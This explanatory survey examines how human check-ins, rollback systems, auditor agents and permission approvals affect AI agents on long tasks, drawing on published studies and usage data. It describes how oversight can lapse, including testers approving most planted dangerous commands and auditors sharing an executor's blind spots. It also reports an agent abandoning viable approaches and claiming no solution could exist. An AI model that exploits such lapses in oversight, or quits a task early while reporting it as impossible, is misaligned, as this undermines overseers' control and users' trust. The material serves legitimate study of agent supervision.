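No test suite can settle whether a research paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs for each project. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading AI conference.

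The agents completed all the engineering, including fixing computing problems and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They gave the agents no guidance on how to improve the research. The agent studying personas used the extra day to try a new method in a nine-hour experiment, but it failed, and the extra time did not save the paper.

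AI reviewers gave the agents many of the same objections as the human experts did, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, so the agents treated both as similarly important.

By the tenth hour, both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The agent working on data changes rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, then argued that no suitable detector could exist, though it still had about 110 hours left. A researcher might have redirected it by asking for a stronger test of one of the rejected ideas. Kirgis and colleagues did not try this, so their study can't show whether it would have worked.

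The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a system that sent it back to work with a new AI review whenever it stopped early. That agent found a better dataset but had most of the same problems. The evidence still comes from only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without people, which they disclose as a possible bias.

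The contrast with Bun suggests that the value of human help depends on what the agents are missing. Sumner's agents had a clear target and needed corrections to how they worked, while the research agents probably needed someone to judge which ideas were worth pursuing. But the two cases also used different models and very different budgets, so they are not a controlled comparison.

### What automatic rollback and review can replace

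Software can take over some of the work of recovering from errors. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system that saves the state before every action. A language model reviews the work when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, the number of steps until the next scheduled review is

L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

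where ρ is the reviewer's estimate of how urgent another look is, from 0 to 1. If the limits are 5 and 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 leads to a review after 9 steps and an urgency of 0.2 to one after 21.

When the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for where the failure began and restores the latest saved state from which the agent can avoid the problem. This preserves as much good work as possible. The system also keeps what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt. In a game, for example, the agent could keep the knowledge that a door needs a key, but not a note that it is carrying the key, because it may not have the key in the restored state.

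A correction gives the next attempt new information, which a plain retry does not. A system built this way by Yu, Yao and colleagues raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks of long tasks. They also prove that the best possible use of their system is at least as good as the best use of a more restricted one, because it can do everything the restricted one can. The proof does not guarantee that the reviewer will choose well.

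*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A manager sets the next piece of work, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it. The auditor doesn't see the executor's reasoning, and the manager marks work as finished only when the audit supports it. The executor starts each piece of work afresh, with only the verified record and the instructions it needs.

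| Benchmark and model | Usual system | With manager, executor and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Part of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

These gains show that automatic supervision can replace some human check-ins, at least where the auditor can inspect the result directly. It's unclear how much of the gains came from the auditor, because the system also changed how the agents planned and kept records. The same model usually filled all three roles, so the auditor might overlook some of the same problems as the executor. An auditor also can't discover a preference that the user has never expressed.

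### Why some actions need a check beforehand

A rollback can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, a message can remain public even after someone has restored the code repository behind it. Retries can add to the harm, since three attempts at a payment might send the money three times.

If a person reviews the payment before it goes out, the agent can redraft it as many times as necessary and the money still moves only once. Reviewing it first makes retries and corrections safe again because they change a proposal instead of a completed action.

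Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those. If a wrong action takes 50 hours to fix, checking beforehand saves an average of 54 minutes per action (0.02 × 0.9 × 50 hours). If it takes six minutes to fix, the same check saves about six seconds. A one-minute review would therefore be worthwhile only in the first case.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating checks before consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, when uncertainty is high, and when other people could be affected. An agent that only reads a file may need no approval, while one that cancels another passenger's booking should probably ask first. Of the 63 documents in their audit, 40 clearly described how agents' access to tools was controlled, but only six clearly described where checks took place. For example, a system might ask before deleting a file but not before sending a message.

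Automatic supervision can help by recognising when to stop. The manager in Ma and colleagues' system can ask the user when the work requires information or permission the agent lacks. But the agent then has to recognise that it needs help, which is much harder than following a rule to ask before every payment.

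## Who starts a check-in, the agent or the person

An agent can follow a rule to ask before every payment without judging how the task is going. Most of a long task has no such obvious stopping points, so a schedule, a person watching, or the agent itself has to determine when a check-in happens.

| What starts the check-in | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | An estimate, made in advance, of how often the agent fails | A serious mistake falls between two checks, while many checks find sound work |
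| An interruption by a watching person | The person's attention and their knowledge of what they want | The person looks away or doesn't recognise the mistake |
| A stop by the agent | The agent's recognition that it needs something | The agent is confidently wrong, or asks too late |

In the 40-hour example with two-hour segments, the person makes 28 checks on average, and 20 of them find nothing wrong. If the agent stopped after every mistake and at no other time, the person would need about eight checks. But if the agent recognises only half of its mistakes and nobody checks otherwise, its half-life just doubles, from four hours to eight, the same as with a reviewer who catches half of the errors.

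A schedule also spaces checks by time, regardless of risk. If the agent deletes a database ten minutes after one check, the next check is almost two hours away. Zhou and colleagues' method puts more checks where steps are less reliable, but it minimises time rather than harm, and somebody has to estimate each step's reliability beforehand.

### What people notice while they watch

A person who watches the agent can respond to what it is doing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). All three depend at least partly on what the developer wanted,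 which the agent may have no way to discover.

Records of real sessions suggest that people raise most problems after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They usually lost little by waiting, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. In a run of several hours, waiting could leave a lot of work to redo.

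*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent. People intervened in 42% of them, with a median of two rounds, and the agent had usually done most of the work before the first one. The other 58% may have needed no help, or people may not have looked closely enough to notice that help was needed.

People can also be present without paying much attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

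Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which has been the default for many Claude Code users since August. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

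Even a well-timed interruption can fail if the agent doesn't act on it. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In one run, the agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route.

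Zou and colleagues also split the necessary information across as many as three interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5% of tasks with no interruptions, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 5% to 21% with two interruptions, but a third did not help. A person who interrupts should therefore check that the agent has changed the work and not just acknowledged the message.

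### Anthropic's data on approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also studied almost a million tool calls from software other companies had built on Claude, but they couldn't link those calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, so a Claude model classified them.

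A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic argues that users give models less autonomy than the models could handle. It also points to METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's estimate is based on how long tasks take skilled humans, while a turn's length is elapsed time. A 45-minute turn might contain several hours of human work, so the comparison only weakly supports the claim.

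Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. At four turns per session, which Anthropic later found to be typical, the newer users interrupted about once every five sessions and the more experienced users about once every three.

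Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

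A higher interruption rate doesn't show that supervision improved. Users who approve everything automatically can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The data don't include how many errors users missed with or without automatic approval.

People appeared to be less involved in harder work when agents ran in other companies' software. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes mislabeled calls as involving a person. But some companies may also have people review the finished work, and Anthropic couldn't see those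 reviews.

### Why the agent stops and why people stop it

In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Claude might instead ask more because complex requests leave more to clarify, or because users doing complex work more often use Plan Mode, where Claude proposes a plan before acting.

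Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for the stops in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other evidence about a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
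| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's stops were for needs that are fairly easy to recognise, such as a missing password or a choice between two designs. The common reasons did not include a suspected mistake in work Claude had treated as finished, though it may have asked for some test results to check for one. In almost a third of interruptions, the person supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong before the agent asked for help, which it might never have done.

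At least 14% of interruptions came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Counting every interruption therefore overstates how often people had to correct the agent.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The difference could come from their users, open-source developers who had chosen to share their sessions. It could also come from a narrower definition of clarification, which might leave out the requests for test results and credentials that Anthropic included in its list of stops. The claim that Claude stops itself more often than people stop it may therefore not be true of all users.

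Anthropic also examined its own employees' sessions and found that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. On its face, this is the study's most encouraging result.

But the success rate covers only the most difficult of four categories of task, while the number of interventions appears to be an average over all sessions. If so, people may not have intervened less on the tasks where success doubled. Employees could also have become better at using the agent over those months, or started shorter sessions. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. Anthropic also didn't report how much time people spent. If each remaining intervention took about 1.6 times as long as before, the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions would have saved no time.

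### Do agents ask at the right moment?

Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Usage data can't show whether Claude's timing is right, because they don't include what would have happened if it had asked earlier, later or not at all.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of clarifications in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed details from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied the missing information at a chosen point in each run, after 10% to 90% of the actions the agent usually needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers controlled when the information arrived.

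They expected a late answer to help less because the agent would already have committed itself to a wrong assumption. If V(t) is the benefit of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing detail, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

A missing goal affects almost every step, so C should rise quickly. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

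| When the detail arrived | Goal (tool-use tasks) | Data source (tool-use tasks) | Goal (coding tasks) | Data source (coding tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
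| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal after 10% of the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it after 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit. This supports asking about the goal almost immediately. The results for data sources are less clear. The benefit was smaller, and it also shrank as the answer came later.

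Even very late answers helped on the coding tasks, contrary to Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. But some of those tasks took only one action, so the "late" answer came at the start. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

In a second test, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. Each of three models completed 100 sessions, spread over seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results apply here, most questions about the goal came too late to help much.

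They may not apply, though. When Gulati and colleagues varied the timing on office tasks like these, information about the goal made no reliable difference at any point, perhaps because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. Asking more often didn't guarantee better results either. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although the models may have differed for reasons unrelated to their questions. The clearest finding is that two of the three agents asked nothing in most sessions, even though all three lacked information that the user would have given them.

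### How many times should an agent fail before asking?

An agent can tell that something has gone wrong by counting its failures, without having to judge its own uncertainty. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Their agent had to work from the image on the screen, without access to hidden information such as the coordinates of resources.

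The agent divided each task into smaller steps. A step failed if it took too long, and the agent then tried to correct itself. It asked a person for help when

number of consecutive failures > n

where the researchers chose n. With n at 3, their usual setting, the agent asked after the fourth failure in a row. The decision to ask was therefore a fixed rule. What the system had learned was how to question the expert. A language model, trained on question-answering exercises unrelated to Minecraft, asked for details and turned the replies into a plan.

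Ten people with Minecraft experience served as the experts, and each went through all 15 tasks once. The easy tasks needed no help. The researchers compared the full system with the agent alone and with a simpler version that only showed the expert a log of the agent's actions.

| Version | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | None |
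| Expert reads the log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Trained model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

The agent working alone could also retry, so the gain came from more than extra attempts. It sometimes lacked a fact any player would know, such as that the easiest way to find stone is to dig down. Without that advice, it could wander the surface indefinitely. Better questions also cut the expert's time by about three-quarters and raised the success rate.

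Wang, He and Lu then varied n on one medium task, making a wooden sword, and one hard task, making a stone pickaxe. On the pickaxe task, raising n from 1 to 3 cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%, but the success rate fell sharply when n exceeded 3. On the sword task, the agent succeeded every time until n exceeded 5.

The agent could therefore go longer without help on the easier task. Wang, He and Lu suggest that on a task with many dependent steps, an agent left alone too long is more likely to reach a state from which it can't recover. Asking after every failure wastes the expert's time on problems the agent would have solved itself, but waiting becomes dangerous sooner on harder tasks.

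How many times the agent should fail before asking for help also depends on how often it fails at things it can do. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy segments and 10% at hard ones, nine in ten first failures are on hard segments, so it should probably ask after the first failure. If it succeeded on only 50% of attempts at easy segments, a segment would be 85% likely to be hard only after three failures in a row.

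The experiment illustrates how difficulty can matter, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. The tasks also differed in more than difficulty, and the hard ones took only about 21 minutes. The human share can fall simply because the agent spends longer failing, although on the pickaxe task the expert's time also fell, to a minimum of 50 to 60 seconds. These figures exclude the time an expert spends waiting to be asked.

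Counting failures works only when the failures are visible. It can catch an agent that runs out of time looking for stone, but not one that treats euros as dollars and might still complete every step. Of the three triggers, only a schedule works without anyone suspecting a problem, so it is worth keeping even when the agent can ask for help.

Scheduled check-ins can be less frequent, though, if the agent also asks for help when it notices a mistake. Suppose the agent in the 40-hour example immediately notices half of its mistakes, and a person helps it fix them. With the same assumptions about review time as before, the interval between check-ins that minimises scheduled review time rises from about two hours to 2.9, and total scheduled review time falls from 8.5 hours to 6.9. The agent would ask for help four or five times, so this saves human time if each request takes less than about 20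 minutes to handle.

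## What usage data show about task length with human help

Most of the experiments on human help used tasks much shorter than a 40-hour project, and several used simulated users or planted errors. AI companies also have records of millions of real tasks, in which people gave anything from constant guidance to none. These records are closer to ordinary work, but people chose which tasks to hand over and when to step in, which makes it harder to tell what their help achieved.

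The January *Economic Index* report (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of an effective horizon by comparing two ways of using Claude. On Claude.ai, a person chats with the model and can reply to each response. Through the API, a customer's own software sends requests to Claude, and Anthropic analysed each request and response separately because it couldn't link them into sessions. Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a skilled person about 3.5 hours in the API data and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. If the chance to reply accounts for the whole difference, human feedback lengthened the horizon about fivefold.

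### How Anthropic measured time and success

Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, judge whether Claude had completed it, and match it to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Anthropic then averaged the time and success for each kind of task and fitted a straight line to the averages from each service.

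| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time without AI | 1.7 h | 3.1 h |
| Average human time with Claude | 5 min | 15 min |
| Tasks judged successful | 49% | 67% |
| Success rate reaches 50% at | 3.5 h | about 19 h |
| Used for work | 74% | 46% |
| Handed over with little back-and-forth | 64% | 32% |
| Computing and mathematical tasks | 52% | 36% |

Anthropic checked the judgments against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai transcripts from users who had sent feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. It claims only that the measures are directionally accurate, so a task rated as longer probably is longer, but the number of hours may be wrong. In earlier work, Claude's time estimates correlated with the time people spent on software tasks.

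Averaging by kind of task makes the horizons harder to interpret. The most common kind on both services, modifying software to correct errors, can range from a one-line fix to an overhaul of a large program. So a kind of task that averages five hours may include few five-hour jobs. Relationships between averages can also change depending on how the data are grouped. In the same report, countries whose users wrote more sophisticated requests had lower success rates, while US states whose users did so had higher ones, at least before Anthropic adjusted for other differences.

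The API horizon also depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Across all API records, the average was 49% success at 1.7 hours. An ordinary regression line passes through the average of its data, so a falling line fitted to individual records would reach 50% before 1.7 hours. Anthropic's line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours, probably because it gives rarely used kinds of task as much weight as common ones. Neither weighting is wrong, but counting each record equally could halve the API horizon.

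### How far the 19 hours can be trusted

The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is an extrapolation. Anthropic extended its line beyond the range of its averages to find where success would fall to 50%. A straight line from the overall average, 67% at 3.1 hours, to 50% at 19 hours roughly approximates Anthropic's line. It falls by about 1.07 percentage points per hour, so a one-point change in the success rate moves the 50% crossing by almost an hour. If Claude's judgments overstated success by five points, the horizon would be about 14 hours instead of 19.

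The assumption that the line stays straight matters even more. Suppose success on Claude.ai instead follows METR's logistic curve, with the same value and slope at 3.1 hours. The curve's slope there is β × p × (1 − p)/t, so

β = 0.0107 × 3.1 / (0.67 × 0.33) = 0.15

and the 50% horizon is

h = 3.1 × (0.67/0.33)^(1/0.15) ≈ 350 hours

An exponential curve with the same value and slope gives about 21 hours. The 350-hour figure shouldn't be taken seriously, but data from short tasks can't rule out the curve that produces it. The 19-hour figure is better read as a sign that success fell slowly over the task lengths people commonly tried.

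The data also give no useful horizon at 80% reliability. Success in the API data was about 60% on tasks of less than an hour, and the approximate Claude.ai line starts at about 70% for a task that takes no time. Many failures therefore seem to have little to do with length. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 19 hours would succeed on 89% of 3.1-hour tasks, but Claude succeeded on 67% of conversations that averaged that length. It would therefore be a mistake to plan check-ins by using 19 hours as the half-life in the earlier formulas.

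### Does the gap measure the value of feedback?

Anthropic suggests that conversation may help by breaking a complex task into smaller steps, with a chance to correct course at each one. Treating the API figure as the unassisted horizon, H(50%, 0), and the Claude.ai figure as the effective horizon, H(50%, m), would give a gain of 19/3.5, or about 5.4.

This ratio would be the causal effect of feedback only if the two services handled the same tasks for similar users, Claude judged both equally well, and they differed only in whether a person could reply. The data also lack the human time, m, for a 19-hour task. The average conversation took 15 minutes for a task that would take a person 3.1 hours without AI, or about 8% of that time, but the share may be very different for longer tasks.

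The API data don't show what an agent does when left alone. Some records come from the middle of a session, so a person may already have given several corrections that aren't counted as help. This could make unassisted work look better than it is. Other records may contain only one step of a longer job, which could make unassisted work look worse. For example, if an agent's response is a command to run tests, Claude has to judge success before seeing the results. METR's agents, by contrast, can take hundreds of steps before anyone scores the result.

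API customers use Claude more for programming, which is harder than much of what people do on Claude.ai. Claude.ai users succeeded with 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests for help with personal life. Overall success is 18 percentage points higher on Claude.ai than on the API, even though Claude.ai tasks are longer on average, and the mix of work probably explains little of that gap. If programming made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations instead of 36%, and success within each kind of work stayed the same, overall success on Claude.ai would fall by only about 1.5 points. Much larger differences may remain within programming, since fixing an error in a chat is a different job from processing thousands of files automatically.

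Users' choices about which tasks to bring could have a stronger effect. Suppose Claude succeeds on 90% of the 19-hour tasks that suit it and 10% of those that don't, and only one in five suits it. It would succeed on 26% of all 19-hour tasks. But if users recognise most of the unsuitable tasks and bring Claude only a quarter of them, it would receive equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable tasks, and its success rate would rise to 50%. The horizon would then reach 19 hours without any feedback.

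API customers look for work they can automate, while chat users may bring tasks that benefit from discussion. Chat users were also more likely to bring tasks they couldn't have done alone, which could lower their success rate. It is therefore unclear whether these choices make feedback look more or less useful than it is.

A conversation can also grow because it is going well. A user who likes the first page of a website Claude makes may ask for nine more, which turns the conversation into a record of success on a much longer task. If the first page is poor, the user may leave, and the record shows a failure on a short task. This would make success fall slowly with length even if users' replies never improved Claude's work.

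Finally, the evidence available to Claude differs between the two kinds of record. In a conversation, a user may say whether the code works, but a single API response usually comes with no reaction. Users can also be satisfied with faulty work. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who failed to resolve a silent defect were still confident in their solution. If Claude overestimated success on Claude.ai by ten points and judged the API records correctly, the approximate line would cross 50% at about ten hours and the ratio would fall from 5.4 to 2.8.

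In UpBench, which used a fixed set of jobs, written feedback and a second attempt raised the completion rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. If feedback on Claude.ai added the same amount at every task length, the approximate line without feedback would reach 50% at six to nine hours, so feedback would increase task length about two- or threefold. This estimate is also rough, partly because UpBench did not test retries without feedback, but a gain of that size is at least as plausible as a fivefold one.

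Anthropic could remove some of the differences between the services by comparing Claude.ai conversations that had little back-and-forth, about a third of the total, with longer exchanges on the same kind of task. But people may keep talking to Claude because its first answer was wrong, and this comparison would not correct for that.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

In a September 2026 report, OpenAI published data on tasks its own researchers gave to coding agents, separating those with human intervention from those without. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

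The usage data are good evidence that people often take part in long tasks that succeed. They don't show how many of those tasks would have failed without human help, or how often a task succeeds after someone steps in.

| How the task was going | What the person did | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Left the agent alone | 30 | 27 |
| Well | Stepped in | 10 | 9 |
| Badly | Left the agent alone | 10 | 1 |
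| Badly | Stepped in | 50 | 20 |

In this example, stepping in raised success on troubled tasks from 10% to 40%. Of the 57 tasks that succeeded, 29 (51%) involved an intervention. Tasks with an intervention still succeeded less often than the rest (48% versus 70%) because people mostly stepped in when the work was already going wrong. Comparing only those two rates would therefore wrongly suggest that people made the work worse.

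The example also shows why the number of tasks that succeed without an intervention differs from the number that would succeed if no help were available. Only 28 of the 100 tasks succeeded without an intervention, but 42 would have succeeded if researchers had left them all alone, because some of the tasks they interrupted would have worked out anyway. Human help therefore added only 15 successes, although 29 tasks succeeded after an intervention.

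For the same reason, it's hard to interpret a fall in interventions, such as the one from 5.4 to 3.3 per session among Anthropic's employees. Agents may have needed less help, or people may have watched less closely. People may also have watched less closely at OpenAI, where agents were doing about three workdays of work for every human workday by August. In a count of tasks with at least one intervention, a ten-second answer also counts the same as an hour of debugging.

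OpenAI's November update reports that in March, agents working on their own completed 13% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If more than half of successful tasks that month also involved an intervention, people and agents together must have completed over 26%. The success rate would then have been at least twice as high with access to help, though the example shows that such a doubling can overstate the help's effect. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so their figures may not be exactly comparable.

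### The 15-minute horizon

The 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is a stricter measure of how much work researchers can hand over without helping. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the chart in OpenAI's September report as showing an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and a similar one for July alone. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time.

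The last two rows give a rough check, with horizons calculated by applying METR's logistic formula to the success rates in OpenAI's November update. The calculation represents each group of tasks by its middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone, two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
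| Success alone, four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizons are close to Naam's reading. Both curves also predict about 87% success on a task of seven and a half minutes, close to the 86% for the shortest group. Some of this agreement may be luck, because estimates at 15 minutes require extending a curve far beyond the two points it passes through. But the agreement makes a large mistake in Naam's reading less likely.

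The 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents may have become much better at some long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Ambiguous requests and faulty tools, which Naam allows for in the later OpenAI estimate, could cause failures on tasks of any length.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain some of the improvement. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

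OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January. Moving a quarter of all tasks from writing serving code to monitoring would raise average success by 13.5 percentage points, even if the agents hadn't improved. A changing mix of tasks could account for a substantial part of the 23-point rise in success on two-to-four-hour tasks, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because monitoring tasks may be shorter.

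The 15-minute figure probably also underestimates the unassisted horizon as METR defines it. OpenAI's researchers could step in at any time, and a task they interrupted no longer counted as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. The size of any underestimate depends on how often people interrupt work that is going well, which the success rates don't measure.

Naam calculates that horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. But Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, that difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The remaining gap would still matter to someone deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

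The figures support Naam's broader point that long research tasks still depend on people. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's AI research tasks but completed none autonomously. The chart's categories describe how people worked with Claude, so they don't show what would have happened if people had left it alone.

### An experiment that could measure the gain

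Researchers could measure the value of check-ins by having the same agent attempt the same tasks under different, randomly assigned check-in schedules. They might use new software and research tasks that take a skilled person 2, 8 or 40 hours. No reviewer should see the same task twice, because someone who has already found an error will find it faster the next time.

| Condition | What a person can do | What it would help measure |
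|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing after setting the task | The unassisted horizon |
| Automatic retries | Nothing, but software restarts runs that fail a test | The gain from extra attempts |
| Check every two hours, verdict only | Accept the segment or order a retry | The gain from human review without new information |
| Check every two hours, with corrections | Also explain errors and change the approach | The gain from corrections and redirections |
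| Check every eight hours, with corrections | The same, but less often | The effect of frequency |
| Agent decides when to ask | Answer and correct when asked | How well the agent times its requests |

Every condition should have the same limit on the agent's computing. Otherwise, reviewed runs might do better only because they had more attempts. Researchers should also count a run as a failure if the reviewer gives up, because leaving out abandoned runs would bring back the selection problem that makes usage data hard to interpret. Experts who don't know which condition produced the work should score the results.

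The researchers would need to record all the human time, including reading, explaining, waiting and repairing files by hand. Another group of people could work on the same tasks without an agent for as long as the reviewers spent helping. If this group got nearly as far as the reviewers and agents did together, most of the gain would come from the reviewers' own work. Fitting a success curve for each check-in schedule would give an effective horizon at 50% and 80% reliability, along with the human time required.

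The number of runs depends on how small an effect the experiment needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65%, using the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166 runs

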